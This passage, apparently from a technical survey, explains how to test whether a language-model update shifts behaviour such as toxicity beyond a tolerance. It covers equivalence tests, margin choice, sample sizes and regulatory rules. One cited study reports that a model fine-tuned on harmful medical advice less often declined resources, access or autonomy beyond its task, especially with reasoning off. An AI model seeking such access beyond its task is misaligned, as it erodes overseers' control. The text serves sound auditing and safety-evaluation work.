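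In Kaplan's results, an exact test would also have raised a false alarm about strict speculative decoding. In this method, a small model proposes tokens and the full model checks them in a way that leaves the probabilities of the replies unchanged apart from rounding. On a Llama model, the average rating still fell by 0.14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.27 to −0.01. The interval excludes zero, so an exact test at the 5% level would have flagged the method, but the whole interval is within the tolerance of 0.3.

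In a second study, a change passed that looked very different under another setting. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that was subtly harmful. One set of test questions measured how often the model declined resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task needed. The table shows the change in that rate, in percentage points, relative to the same model trained only on correct advice:

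| Share of harmful answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful advice was within 3 points of the reference model with reasoning on, but it scored 30 points lower with reasoning off. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the share of harmful answers to new medical questions rose from 2% to 42%. A developer who tested only with reasoning on could have approved a model that was much worse for any customer who turned reasoning off to save money. Three points is the smallest tolerance at which the model would have passed, not one that Kaplan fixed in advance. It also doesn't account for differences between servers, which shifted the unmodified model's results by up to about 3 points.

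Two other studies tested changes made by providers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how five changes of model version affected essay scoring. The researchers predicted that agreement, on a standard measure for raters, would stay within their tolerance. None of the five changes passed. Agreement rose by 0.025 to 0.059 between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, then fell by 0.090 to 0.128 between 4.5 and 4.6.

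*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) compares replies from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 collected about a year apart. The paper examines nine differences in how the model treated company founders, for example by sex, origin or university. A joint test for any change gave a p-value of 0.005, so a zero-tolerance test would have raised an alarm. With a tolerance of 0.20 standard deviations, five of the nine differences passed an equivalence test. With a tolerance of 0.10, none did, and there was too little data to expect a pass for the comparisons by origin. The earlier replies include no record of which model produced them, so the researchers relied on their collection code to attribute them to GPT-4.1.

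Developers who claim that a modified model is equivalent to the original rarely run such a test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 such claims about compressed models from research papers, official model descriptions and vendors' documentation. None stated a numerical tolerance in advance.

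## How should the tolerated shift be chosen?

Someone has to choose the tolerated shift, because measuring how far a model's behaviour has moved does not show how much movement is acceptable. Researchers have based the choice on variation they already accept or on disagreement among people, or have fixed a round number in advance. A company or regulator can also base it on the harm that a shift would do.

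### Variation the tester already accepts

A company that lets customers run its model at either of two temperatures, and considers both safe, has little reason to reject an update that changes the model's behaviour less than switching between those temperatures does. Richter and colleagues used this approach to set their lowest tolerance, 0.0038, by changing Llama 3's sampling settings, including raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2. The method is convenient because it measures the tolerance in the same units as the test, with the same prompts and scoring function.

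The alternative settings were chosen to be realistic enough that the model would not produce gibberish, but different enough to change its behaviour. The second requirement makes the tolerance partly the tester's choice, since milder settings would probably have given a smaller distance. The reasoning also depends on someone having actually accepted the variant, and a regulator who certified a model at a temperature of 0.7 has not approved it at 1.2.

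A more serious weakness is that the tolerance is looser when the baseline model is erratic. Suppose the baseline model in the running example gives 2.0% toxic replies at one temperature and 2.3% at the other. The tolerance is then 0.3 percentage points, and update B fails because its rate of 4.0% is a shift of 2.0 points. If the second figure were 4.5%, the tolerance would be 2.5 points and update B would pass, although users would see the same doubling of toxic replies. The translation experiment had a similar problem, because it set the tolerance by the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. That effect was eight times as large for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 as for the 8-billion-parameter one, although the imaginary developer's needs were the same.

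Accepted variation is more useful as a lower limit on the tolerance. If moving between two approved servers changes the toxic rate by 0.2 points, a tolerance of 0.1 points will cause unwanted alarms. A clearly unacceptable model can supply an upper limit. Richter and colleagues took their highest tolerance from the uncensored Llama 3, a model an auditor would want to catch. But that tolerance is 20 times their lowest, so the two limits still leave a wide range to choose from.

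### Disagreement among people

If people cannot agree on which replies are toxic, a very small shift in the toxic rate may have no clear meaning. Their disagreement could therefore set the scale for the tolerance. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to a different problem, whether a language model can replace one annotator in a human group. They measured the group's agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Then they replaced each person in turn with GPT-4o mini and ran an equivalence test on the change in agreement.

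Equivalence tests usually call the tolerance a margin. He and colleagues set theirs by multiplying the difference in agreement between two separate groups of people by a fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, that controls how strict the test is. They argue that this margin reflects what people already tolerate from each other, whereas many cut-offs are arbitrary. As a check, they replaced people with random labels. In the table, a p-value below 0.05 means the replacement passed.

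| | Film ratings | Truthfulness of political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among people | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Agreement with GPT-4o mini in the group | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Agreement with random labels in the group | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin (± standard deviation over ten runs) | 0.025 ± 0.014 | 0.034 ± 0.030 |
| p-value, GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

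The margin worked reasonably well for the film ratings. For the truthfulness ratings, random labels came closer to passing than GPT-4o mini did. The random labels lowered agreement by only 0.008, about a quarter of the average margin, because the people agreed little better than chance. Each test also replaced only one of the 43 people, and He and colleagues show that the effect of a single replacement shrinks in proportion to group size. The margin was also unstable, with a standard deviation almost as large as its average. It would have been zero if the two groups had happened to agree equally well.

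Disagreement about individual replies also does not make a general rise in unsafe answers harmless. The three native speakers who checked the Korean answers for Nikkumbh and colleagues differed on how much the share of unsafe answers had risen, but all found a rise. With a tolerance as wide as their disagreement, the test might not have detected it.

### A number of points fixed in advance

Many researchers simply state a tolerated shift before they collect data. Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues at Microsoft chose five percentage points in *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026). They tested whether a cheaper model could match a more expensive one at turning written rules for a customer contact centre into executable workflows. The cheaper models could use a new method that leaves part of the work to a conventional program, while the expensive ones received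 a single long prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each of 635 workflows was valid.

| Comparison | Difference in valid workflows | 90% confidence interval | Smallest margin that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat against GPT-5.2 | +0.8 points | −2.0 to +3.6 | ±4 |
| GPT-5.3-chat against Claude Opus 4.6 | −3.5 points | −6.4 to −0.5 | ±7 |
| GPT-4.1 against GPT-5.2 | −8.4 points | −11.8 to −4.9 | ±12 |
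| GPT-4.1 against Claude Opus 4.6 | −12.6 points | −15.9 to −9.3 | more than ±15 |

Only the first comparison passed at ±5 points. Iyer and colleagues had fixed the margin beforehand, so they could not widen it to make the second pass, and they describe that result as near-parity instead of equivalence. Readers who need a stricter or looser margin can use the last column to apply it to the same results.

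A fixed tolerance is easy to state and check, but the same number can be strict for one behaviour and too loose for another. Iyer and colleagues call five points a strict tolerance. It may be for their product, because a person reviews each workflow before it is used, and a wrong one mainly takes time to correct. If the same tolerance were applied to toxicity in the running example, the toxic rate could rise from 2.0% to 7.0%, and update B would pass easily.

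The verdict can also depend on which tolerance is chosen. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, none of the differences that passed at the wider tolerance passed at half that tolerance. A tester who has no reason for choosing one tolerance over another should at least report the confidence interval, as Iyer and colleagues do.

### Margins chosen after seeing the results

The smallest passing margin in the last table is the distance from zero to the far end of the confidence interval, rounded up. Every comparison therefore passes at some margin. If the tester chooses the margin after seeing the interval, a pass shows only that the margin was wide enough.

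Suppose a developer collects 1,140 replies each from the baseline model and update B, and measures a 2.0-point rise in the toxic rate, with a 90% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 3.2 points. If the developer then declares any rise below 3.5 points negligible, update B passes the equivalence test although it has doubled the toxic rate. An update whose true shift is at or beyond the margin passes at most about 5% of the time if the margin is fixed in advance, but it always passes if the developer widens the margin to fit the data.

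Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, disclosed that they chose their margin after seeing the main results. They changed how often models attempted harmful actions by adding a vector to the models' internal activations. They calculated one vector from the behaviour of the original model and another from that of a copy quantized to 4 bits, then tested whether the two had the same effect. A reviewer suggested the margin of ±7 points.

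All five comparisons by Bonás and colleagues passed with a margin of ±7 points. The measured effects differed by at most 1.8 points, but one confidence interval reached −5.47, so only four would have passed with a margin of ±5. The researchers label the analysis exploratory and say that nobody had independently established seven points as negligible. A reader with a separate reason to accept seven points can still use the intervals, but the fact that they fit within that margin is not such a reason.

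A tester can avoid the problem by recording the tolerance, the prompt set and the scoring function before either model answers a prompt. An outside auditor may want the developer to hand over that record in advance, because the developer has often already run informal tests and has a good idea which tolerance the update would pass.

### Working back from the harm

None of these methods accounts for how a shift would affect people. Suppose the model in the running example answers a million prompts a day. At a toxic rate of 2.0%, it gives 20,000 toxic replies a day. The tolerance of 0.005 allows a rise of half a percentage point, which is 5,000 more toxic replies a day. Update A adds 1,000 and update B adds 20,000.

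The company can divide the number of additional toxic replies it is prepared to accept each day by the total number of replies each day. If it accepts 1,000 more toxic replies in 1,000,000, the tolerance is 0.001. The result depends on how much people use the model. At 10,000 replies a day, a shift of half a percentage point adds only 50 toxic replies. If use grows tenfold, the tolerance has to shrink tenfold to keep the number of additional toxic replies the same.

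A company can also set the limit by comparing costs. Suppose each toxic reply costs it $2 in complaints and moderation, and the update saves $4,000 a day in computing. The update saves money overall as long as it adds fewer than 2,000 toxic replies a day, which gives a tolerance of 0.002 if the model writes a million replies a day. A regulator would probably choose a smaller tolerance, because part of the harm falls on readers and does not appear in the company's accounts.

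This method gives a reason for the tolerance that other people can examine and dispute, but it needs information that testers often lack. The price of a toxic reply is a guess, and the calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble what users send. Test sets often consist of prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. If only one real prompt in a hundred is like these, and the others never lead to toxic replies, an increase of half a percentage point on the test set means about 50 more toxic replies a day instead of 5,000.

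The resulting tolerance may also be too small to test. In the earlier calculation, detecting a difference of 0.1 points took about 315,000 replies from each model. If a tester cannot collect that many, it is more honest to keep the tolerance and report that the data are inconclusive than to widen the tolerance until the available replies are enough.

### A tolerance belongs to one measurement

A value of ε that works well for one model and behaviour usually doesn't work for other models and behaviours, because ε is a distance, and the same change in behaviour has a different distance in each system of measurement.

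If every reply scores 0.100 for toxicity before an update and 0.101 after it, the Wasserstein distance is 0.001, because each score has moved by that amount. The total variation distance is 1, its largest possible value, because the two models never produce the same score. The scale can also vary within one kind of distance. With Richter and colleagues' neural net distance, update B is 0.0196 from the baseline if the networks' outputs can go up to 0.49, but 0.010 if the limit is 0.25. With a tolerance of 0.015, update B would be flagged in the first case and accepted in the second.

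How the tester estimates the distance also matters. Richter and colleagues' estimate depends on the batch size and the maximum number of prompts in the test, so a tester who changes either should estimate ε again. Their estimate also behaves more like log growth than like the distance they define, so it can be far smaller than that distance. A tester who used it as ε in the repaired betting test, where the price depends on the stake, could get alarms for the same variant that was meant to be acceptable.

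Changing the prompts can have as large an effect. With a tolerance of five points, Nikkumbh and colleagues' fine-tuned model would fail on Korean prompts but pass on the same requests in English. On a set with one Korean prompt for every nine English ones, the shift would be about 2.1 points, so it would pass.

Scoring functions differ just as much. Bonás and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.5 judge the same replies from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 800 without an intervention and 800 with it. The share of replies judged to contain harmful actions fell from 53.6% to 15.0% with Claude as the judge, and from 18.3% to 5.9% with Grok. The fall in percentage points was more than three times as large with Claude, so a tolerance that suits one judge is wrong for the other.

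Richter and colleagues point out one exception. If one scoring function only rescales another, so that each score can be converted back, a sufficiently flexible betting network can undo the rescaling. Two separate classifiers, or two cut-offs for what counts as toxic, are not related in this way.

A tester who monitors several behaviours therefore needs several tolerances. The test by Richter and colleagues accepts only one, for the distance between all the scores taken together. For separate tolerances, they suggest running several tests on the same replies and dividing the false alarm rate among them. With five behaviours and an overall rate of 5%, each test has a rate of 1%, so its wealth has to reach 100 instead of 20 to raise an alarm.

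### What official rules require

Drug regulators use a fixed margin to decide whether a generic drug is close enough to the original. They normally compare the two drugs' average total and peak concentrations in the blood, and require the 90% confidence interval for each ratio of generic to original to lie between 80% and 125%. This is an equivalence test, and regulators tighten the margin for drugs where a small change in dose can be dangerous. Because the margin is a ratio, the absolute shift it allows grows with the baseline. The same limits would allow a toxic rate of 2.0% to move to anything from 1.6% to 2.5%, and a rate of 20% to move to anything from 16% to 25%.

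For medical devices that contain AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leaves more to the manufacturer. Its nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the manufacturer describe the changes it plans, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what their effects will be. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a change needs a new application if it is not in the plan or cannot meet the plan's acceptance criteria.

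The limits are therefore specific to each device. This is appropriate because a tolerated shift chosen for one measurement cannot be reused for another. It also prevents the manufacturer from choosing the criteria after seeing how the update performs. The strictness of the limits depends on what the manufacturer proposes and what the FDA accepts.

The European Union's AI Act relies more on judgement. It places stricter requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants. A "substantial modification" of such a system triggers new obligations. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, explains that the reference point is the initial conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A change that this assessment did not anticipate is likely to count as substantial. The classification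 therefore depends mainly on whether someone foresaw the change, rather than on how far the behaviour moved, which is what a tolerance test measures.

Schnurr illustrates the difficulty with a retailer that uses an AI system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds analysis of video recordings, the modification is probably substantial. Several smaller changes are much less clear:

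- The retailer uses the unchanged system for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts performance across demographic groups.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy.

A numerical tolerance could help with the last three. For example, the vendor could state in the initial assessment that the share of applicants shortlisted from each group may change by no more than two percentage points, and test every update against that limit. But Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider that anticipates a wide range of changes has more freedom to make them later, much as an erratic baseline model leads to a loose tolerance.

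Another of Schnurr's examples shows that limiting the change in one system may not protect another system that uses its output. A hospital's AI system estimates the risk of surgery, and a second system uses the estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient on the ward. The first system's vendor recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but the ward system may work less well because the risk scores it receives now have a different meaning.

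General-purpose systems such as chatbots usually have no initial conformity assessment, so they have no official baseline for comparison. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, and the rules for high-risk systems will apply only from late 2027 or 2028.

Vendors of AI models have not filled the gap for compressed models, at least in the 16 equivalence claims that Singh examined. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends that organisations set their own thresholds and link each to an action, such as blocking a release, requiring further review or starting an incident response. The tester can then use different values of ε for different purposes. In the running example, evidence of a rise above 0.2 points could lead to a review of the new toxic replies, while evidence of a rise above 0.5 points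 could block the update.

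## How much data does it take to say that a shift is within the tolerance?

In a tolerance test, as in an exact test, the absence of an alarm may only mean that the tester had too little data. Researchers in many fields overlook this. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched one psychology journal and found the words "no effect" in 108 articles, almost all of which based that conclusion on a nonsignificant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, still count this error among the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

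The running example shows the problem. The baseline model's toxic rate is 2.0%, update A's is 2.1%, update B's is 4.0%, and the tolerance is half a percentage point. Suppose the measured rates equal the true ones:

| | Replies per model | Measured rise | 90% confidence interval | Exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | 1,000 | 0.1 points | −0.9 to 1.1 points | no alarm |
| Update A | 20,000 | 0.1 points | −0.1 to 0.3 points | no alarm |
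| Update B | 300 | 2.0 points | −0.3 to 4.3 points | no alarm |
| Update B | 1,000 | 2.0 points | 0.7 to 3.3 points | alarm |

The exact test gives the same result in three of the four rows, but only the 20,000 replies from update A rule out a rise of more than half a percentage point. The 300 replies from update B are consistent with both no change and a tripling of the toxic rate.

### Presuming that the shift is too large

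An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses of the tolerance test:

H₀: D ≥ ε against H₁: D < ε

Rejecting the null hypothesis now means passing the update. The most common version is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, explains it for drug trials in which a company has to show that two versions of a drug reach the blood in similar amounts. For a toxic rate, the steps are:

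1. Fix the tolerance ε and the highest acceptable probability of passing a bad update, usually 5%.
2. Collect replies from both models, and calculate the measured rise d and its standard error s.
3. Test the hypothesis that the rate has risen by ε or more. Reject it if (ε − d)/s is at least 1.645.
4. Test the hypothesis that the rate has fallen by ε or more. Reject it if (d + ε)/s is at least 1.645.
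5. Pass the update only if the data reject both hypotheses.

With 20,000 replies from update A, the standard error is about 0.14 points. The two test statistics are 0.4/0.14 ≈ 2.8 and 0.6/0.14 ≈ 4.2, so the update passes. With 1,000 replies, the standard error is about 0.63 points and the statistic for the test against a rise is only 0.4/0.63 ≈ 0.6, so the update does not pass.

The tester runs two tests at the 5% level, but the overall probability of passing a bad update is still at most 5%. The toxic rate can't have both risen by ε and fallen by ε, so at most one of the two hypotheses is true, and the tester passes a bad update only by wrongly rejecting that one. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies inside the tolerance gives the same answer, because that interval leaves out 5% at each end.

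### Three verdicts

A tester who compares the interval with the tolerance can reach three verdicts. The data show that the shift exceeds the tolerance if the whole interval is beyond it, and that the shift is within the tolerance if the whole interval is inside it. If the interval crosses a limit, the question is undecided. The betting test of Richter and colleagues can only give the first verdict, because it either raises an alarm or keeps collecting data.

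An update can pass an equivalence test even if an exact test would flag it, as strict speculative decoding did in Kaplan's trial. *Conditional equivalence testing* describes a procedure that does not allow for this, because it runs the equivalence test only if an exact test has found no difference. This is a poor fit for model updates. With enough replies, the exact test flags almost any update, so the tester would almost never get to show that a change is harmless.

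For example, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, compared how well current language models solve logic puzzles in English and in Korean, with a margin of ±10 percentage points fixed in advance. The same statistics apply to comparing two versions of a model. They left three of the 15 models out of this analysis because those models solved fewer than 3% of all the puzzles. A model with such a low score can't drop by ten points, so it would pass automatically.

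For three types of puzzle, the models received the same 900 puzzles in both languages. An exact test found a difference for four of the 12 models:

| Model | English minus Korean | p-value, exact test | p-value, equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +4.8 points | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.3 points | 0.04 | 0.00003 |
| Gemini 3.1 | +2.4 points | 0.04 | below 0.00001 |
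| EXAONE-4.0 | −3.2 points | 0.04 | 0.00001 |

All four differences count as equivalent within ±10 points, as do those of the other eight models. The evidence for equivalence is stronger than the evidence for a difference. Choi and colleagues corrected the equivalence tests for the number of models but did not correct the exact tests. None of the four differences would remain significant after the same correction.

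The verdict for DeepSeek-V4-Flash depends on the margin. Its p-values imply a standard error of about 1.85 points, which gives a 90% confidence interval of roughly 1.8 to 7.8 points. With a margin of ±10 points, the difference is within the tolerance. The result would be undecided with ±5 points, and the difference would exceed the tolerance with ±1 point.

Most comparisons of compressed models with their originals are inconclusive. Singh collected published question-by-question results for 1,707 such comparisons and tested them for equivalence within a margin of two percentage points. Among versions of older models that volunteers had compressed, 4.9% passed the equivalence test, 26.5% showed a difference on an exact test, and 69.2% did neither. Among newer versions from one company, the figures were 17.2%, 6.1% and 77.7%. (They add up to slightly more than 100% because a few comparisons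 did both.) The newer methods change the models less, but the test sets are usually too small to show that the change is within the margin.

### Why high power is not enough

Before equivalence tests became standard, drug companies often used what Schuirmann calls the power approach. They tested for any difference at the 5% level. If they found no significant difference, and estimated that the test had at least 80% power to detect a difference as large as the margin, they declared the drugs equivalent.

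If a pass requires a nonsignificant difference and sufficient estimated power, more precise data can turn a pass into a failure. In Schuirmann's example, the margin is ±20 units and the measured difference between two drugs is 10. With a standard error of 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power is sufficient, so the drugs pass. With a standard error of 2, the difference is significant, so they fail. The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) instead passes the drugs if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. In a trial of the size Schuirmann considers, that interval is about −1 to 21 units with the larger standard error, which is undecided, and about 6 to 14 with the smaller one, which passes.

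The power approach also passes too many bad products in some studies. When the true difference between two drugs is exactly at the margin, its probability of declaring them equivalent can reach 6% in a small study and approaches 20% as studies get larger. Many users believed this probability was 5%.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a method for checking whether an AI agent has got worse after a change to its prompt, tools or model. The method returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, which is better than counting every result without an alarm as a pass. But its null hypothesis is that the agent has not got worse, and it relies on the test's power to limit missed failures. A developer who wants evidence that an agent's success rate has fallen by less than, say, five percentage points should use a fall of five points or more as the null hypothesis.

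### Who should have to prove what

If the result is undecided, the tester has to choose a default. A tester who presumes that the update is harmless goes ahead with it, while one who presumes that the shift is too large holds it back for more data or a full evaluation. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), which uses TOST to compare translation scores, says that the procedure "shifts the burden of proof".

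If an update goes ahead unless someone proves an excessive shift, a developer who wants approval benefits from a small sample. Requiring the developer to prove that the shift is small removes this incentive, because a small sample then only delays approval. But a large sample doesn't protect against bad scoring. A classifier that can't distinguish toxic replies from harmless ones will flag about the same share of replies from the original and updated models, so almost any update will pass once the sample is large enough. The tester should therefore first check that the scoring function detects a model known to be worse, such as the uncensored Llama 3 that Richter and colleagues used for reference.

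In an internal audit, whether to presume that a shift is within the tolerance depends on how the team will use the result. A development team may produce dozens of experimental versions and discard most of them. Proving that each is within the tolerance would waste replies, so it makes sense to continue unless a test finds that the shift exceeds the tolerance. Before a release, the team is deciding whether to rely on the old safety evaluation instead of repeating it. The old results apply only if the behaviour has stayed close to what the evaluators measured, so the team should have to show that the shift is within the tolerance.

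The case for placing the burden of proof on the provider is even stronger in an external audit. The provider knows what it changed, has both versions of the model and can generate replies at cost. The regulator has to pay for API access and may no longer be able to query the baseline model. If the regulator had to prove that an update's shift exceeded the tolerance, most updates would pass because it couldn't afford enough replies to prove it.

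The main objection to requiring proof is that it could delay an update that fixes a dangerous fault. A small company may also be unable to afford a large test. A regulator could let urgent fixes go ahead provisionally and require the proof later. It can't ask for proof about a change that nobody has announced, so it still needs to run an exact or tolerance test between announced updates. If that test raises an alarm, the provider would have to show that the shift is acceptable.

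According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers who sign the European Union's voluntary code for the most capable general-purpose models must have independent outsiders assess a model's most serious risks, unless the model is already proven comparably safe or the developer can't find suitable evaluators. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also excuses developers from some publication duties for "similarly safe or safer" models. It lists large enough samples and measurements of statistical power among the signs of a sound evaluation. But its definition of a similar model refers to "materially similar capabilities, propensities, and affordances" without giving a numerical threshold. A developer and a regulator would have to agree on a tolerance before either could test statistically whether a model is similar enough.

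### How many replies each verdict needs

The number of replies needed depends on how far the true shift is from the tolerance. Let n be the number of replies from each model, p and p′ the two toxic rates, and δ the true rise. The standard error of the measured rise is √(V/n), where V = p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′).

To show that the rise exceeds ε, the measured rise has to be at least 1.645 standard errors above it. This happens 80% of the time if the true rise is another 0.842 standard errors higher, or 2.487 above ε in total. To show that the rise is below ε, the true rise has to be 2.487 standard errors below it. Both cases lead to the same formula:

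n = 2.487² × V / (δ − ε)²

For update B, this gives 6.18 × 0.0580/0.015², or about 1,600 replies from each model to show that the update exceeds the tolerance. For update A, it gives 6.18 × 0.0402/0.004², or about 15,500 replies to show that the update is within the tolerance. An exact test needs about 315,000 replies to detect that update A has changed anything, which is about 20 times as many.

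The sample grows with one over the square of the gap between the true shift and the tolerance, much as in the betting test of Chugg and colleagues. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives a formula for equivalence trials with the same squared gap in the denominator. The next table applies the rule to several updates:

| True toxic rate of the update | Gap from the tolerance | Correct verdict | Replies per model |
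|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 0.5 points | within | 9,700 |
| 2.1% | 0.4 points | within | 15,500 |
| 2.4% | 0.1 points | within | 266,000 |
| 2.6% | 0.1 points | exceeds | 278,000 |
| 3.0% | 0.5 points | exceeds | 12,000 |
| 4.0% | 1.5 points | exceeds | 1,600 |

No sample is large enough to settle whether an update at exactly 2.5% is within the tolerance. For any fixed number of replies, the test will often be inconclusive when the shift is close to the tolerance. With 20,000 replies from each model, this applies to rises between about 0.15 and about 0.9 percentage points.

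These figures cover only the test against a rise. If a fall of half a point would also matter, the update has to pass both one-sided tests. The required number of replies then increases from 15,500 to about 16,200 for update A, and from 9,700 to about 13,400 for an update with no shift. The increase is larger with no shift because the measured difference can then be too far from zero in either direction. Lakens allows for this by splitting the permitted 20% failure rate equally between the two directions.

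Sending both models the same prompts can reduce the sample needed. V is then approximately the share of prompts on which the two scores disagree. Suppose that 0.5% of the prompts get a toxic reply only from the baseline model, and another 0.6% only from update A. V falls from 0.040 to 0.011, and the tester needs about 4,250 prompts instead of 15,500.

Singh calculated how many questions various benchmarks need, based on how often compressed models disagree with their originals. On MMLU, they typically disagree on 14% of questions, and a margin of two points requires 2,164 questions. Ignoring the fact that both models answer the same questions would raise that figure to 7,727. GPQA, a harder benchmark, needs only 749 because the models typically disagree on 4.8% of its questions. But these numbers are too low for the 80% power that Singh intends. The formula assumes no true shift but allows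 a 20% failure rate in each direction, so the power is only about 60%. Lakens's correction raises the requirement for MMLU to about 3,000 questions.

A few thousand short replies cost little if a program can score them. Testing agents is more expensive, because each trial is a whole task with many steps. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15. At those prices, 15,500 runs would cost between $77,500 and $232,500 for each model.

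A tester who hopes to finish early can't simply repeat TOST after every batch, but can reverse the bets of the repaired betting test. One gambler bets that the rate has risen by less than ε, with the betting score

S = 1 + λ(ε − (b′ − b))

where b and b′ are the two models' yes/no scores and λ is again a positive stake. If the true rise is at least ε, the average score is at most 1, so the probability of ever reaching a wealth of 20 is at most 5%. A second gambler bets in the same way against a fall of ε or more. The update passes once both have reached 20. With the best stakes, this takes roughly 15,000 prompts for update A, about as many as the fixed test.

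### Comparing more than two outcomes

A reply can take vastly more forms than the two values of a yes/no score. In work on tolerant testing, computer scientists have studied how the amount of data needed grows with the number of possible outcomes. The tester sets two limits, ε₁ and a larger ε₂, on the distance between the two distributions of replies, which is the total variation distance up to a constant factor. The test has to accept if the distance is at most ε₁ and reject if it is at least ε₂. It can give either answer in between, which avoids the cases that would need unlimited data.

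Suppose there are k possible outcomes and the tester knows the baseline distribution exactly. For a fixed ε₂, an exact test, with ε₁ = 0, needs on the order of √k samples. If ε₁ is half of ε₂, the test needs on the order of k/log k samples, which grows almost as fast as k. For one token from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256, √k is about 360 and k/log k is about 10,900. These figures illustrate how the required sample size grows with k. The actual sizes also depend on constants and on ε₂.

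The difference comes from coincidences, where two replies are identical. Suppose a baseline model chooses evenly among 10,000 stock replies, so two replies coincide with probability 1 in 10,000. After one update, the model stops using half of these replies and uses the rest twice as often. The distance is 0.5, and coincidences become twice as common. An exact test can detect this shift by counting coincidences, which start to appear after about √k replies, where k is the number of possible replies (so about 100 here). After a different update, the model gives one reply 5% of the time and otherwise changes very little. The distance is only about 0.05, but coincidences become about 26 times as common. A tester who has to accept the small shift and reject the large one can't rely on this count, because the small shift raises it more, and needs much more information about the probabilities of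 individual replies.

Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out what happens between these two cases. They give a test for which the number of samples is at most proportional to

√k/ε₂² + k × max(ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²)

They also prove that no test can improve on this by more than a factor of about log k. The first term is the cost of an exact test, and the second is the additional cost of the tolerance. With 10,000 outcomes and ε₂ = 0.2, the formula gives these values, before multiplying by the unknown constant:

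| Tolerated distance ε₁ | Value of the formula |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 |
| 0.05 | 18,125 |
| 0.1 | 65,000 |

Very small tolerances therefore require almost no extra data. The extra data needed is no more than the exact test itself uses, as long as ε₁ is no larger than both 1/√k and ε₂/k^(1/4). Here ε₁ can be as large as 0.01, five times the tolerance previously known to require almost no extra data. Above 0.01, the amount of data needed depends on ε₁/ε₂² rather than ε₁/ε₂. Halving both limits leaves ε₁/ε₂ unchanged but doubles ε₁/ε₂², so the test needs more data.

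Someone comparing two language models usually has only samples from both. Canonne and colleagues find that, in this case, allowing a tolerance requires the same number of additional samples as when one distribution is known, but the exact test needs more. For a fixed ε₂ and a large number of outcomes k, the exact test needs on the order of k^(2/3) samples, and k^(2/3) is about 2,500 for one Llama 3 token.

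A good exact test is not always a good tolerant test. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem in which the tester measures many quantities with bell-curve errors. For exact testing, summing the squared deviations, as the classical χ² test does, works as well as summing the absolute deviations, apart from constant factors. But the sum of absolute deviations can tolerate much larger harmless shifts without losing power, about ten times larger with 10,000 quantities. Squaring gives too much weight to a large change in a single quantity, like the single reply that became more common in the example above.

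All these results are for the most difficult distributions. *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) shows that if nearly all the probability falls on a small set of outcomes, the tester can learn the distribution approximately from a number of samples proportional to the size of that set. A prompt that asks for a colour may have thousands of possible answers, but a model might use only five of them regularly. Long free-form replies are rarely concentrated in this way. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 10²⁵⁵ possible replies of 50 tokens, and no tester could collect enough samples to show that two arbitrary distributions over them are close.

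### What a yes/no score saves and gives up

Scoring each reply as toxic or not toxic reduces these possibilities to two. The number of replies needed then depends only on V and the gap between the shift and the tolerance, not on the length of the replies or the size of the vocabulary. This is why 15,500 replies are enough for update A, even if no two of them are the same.

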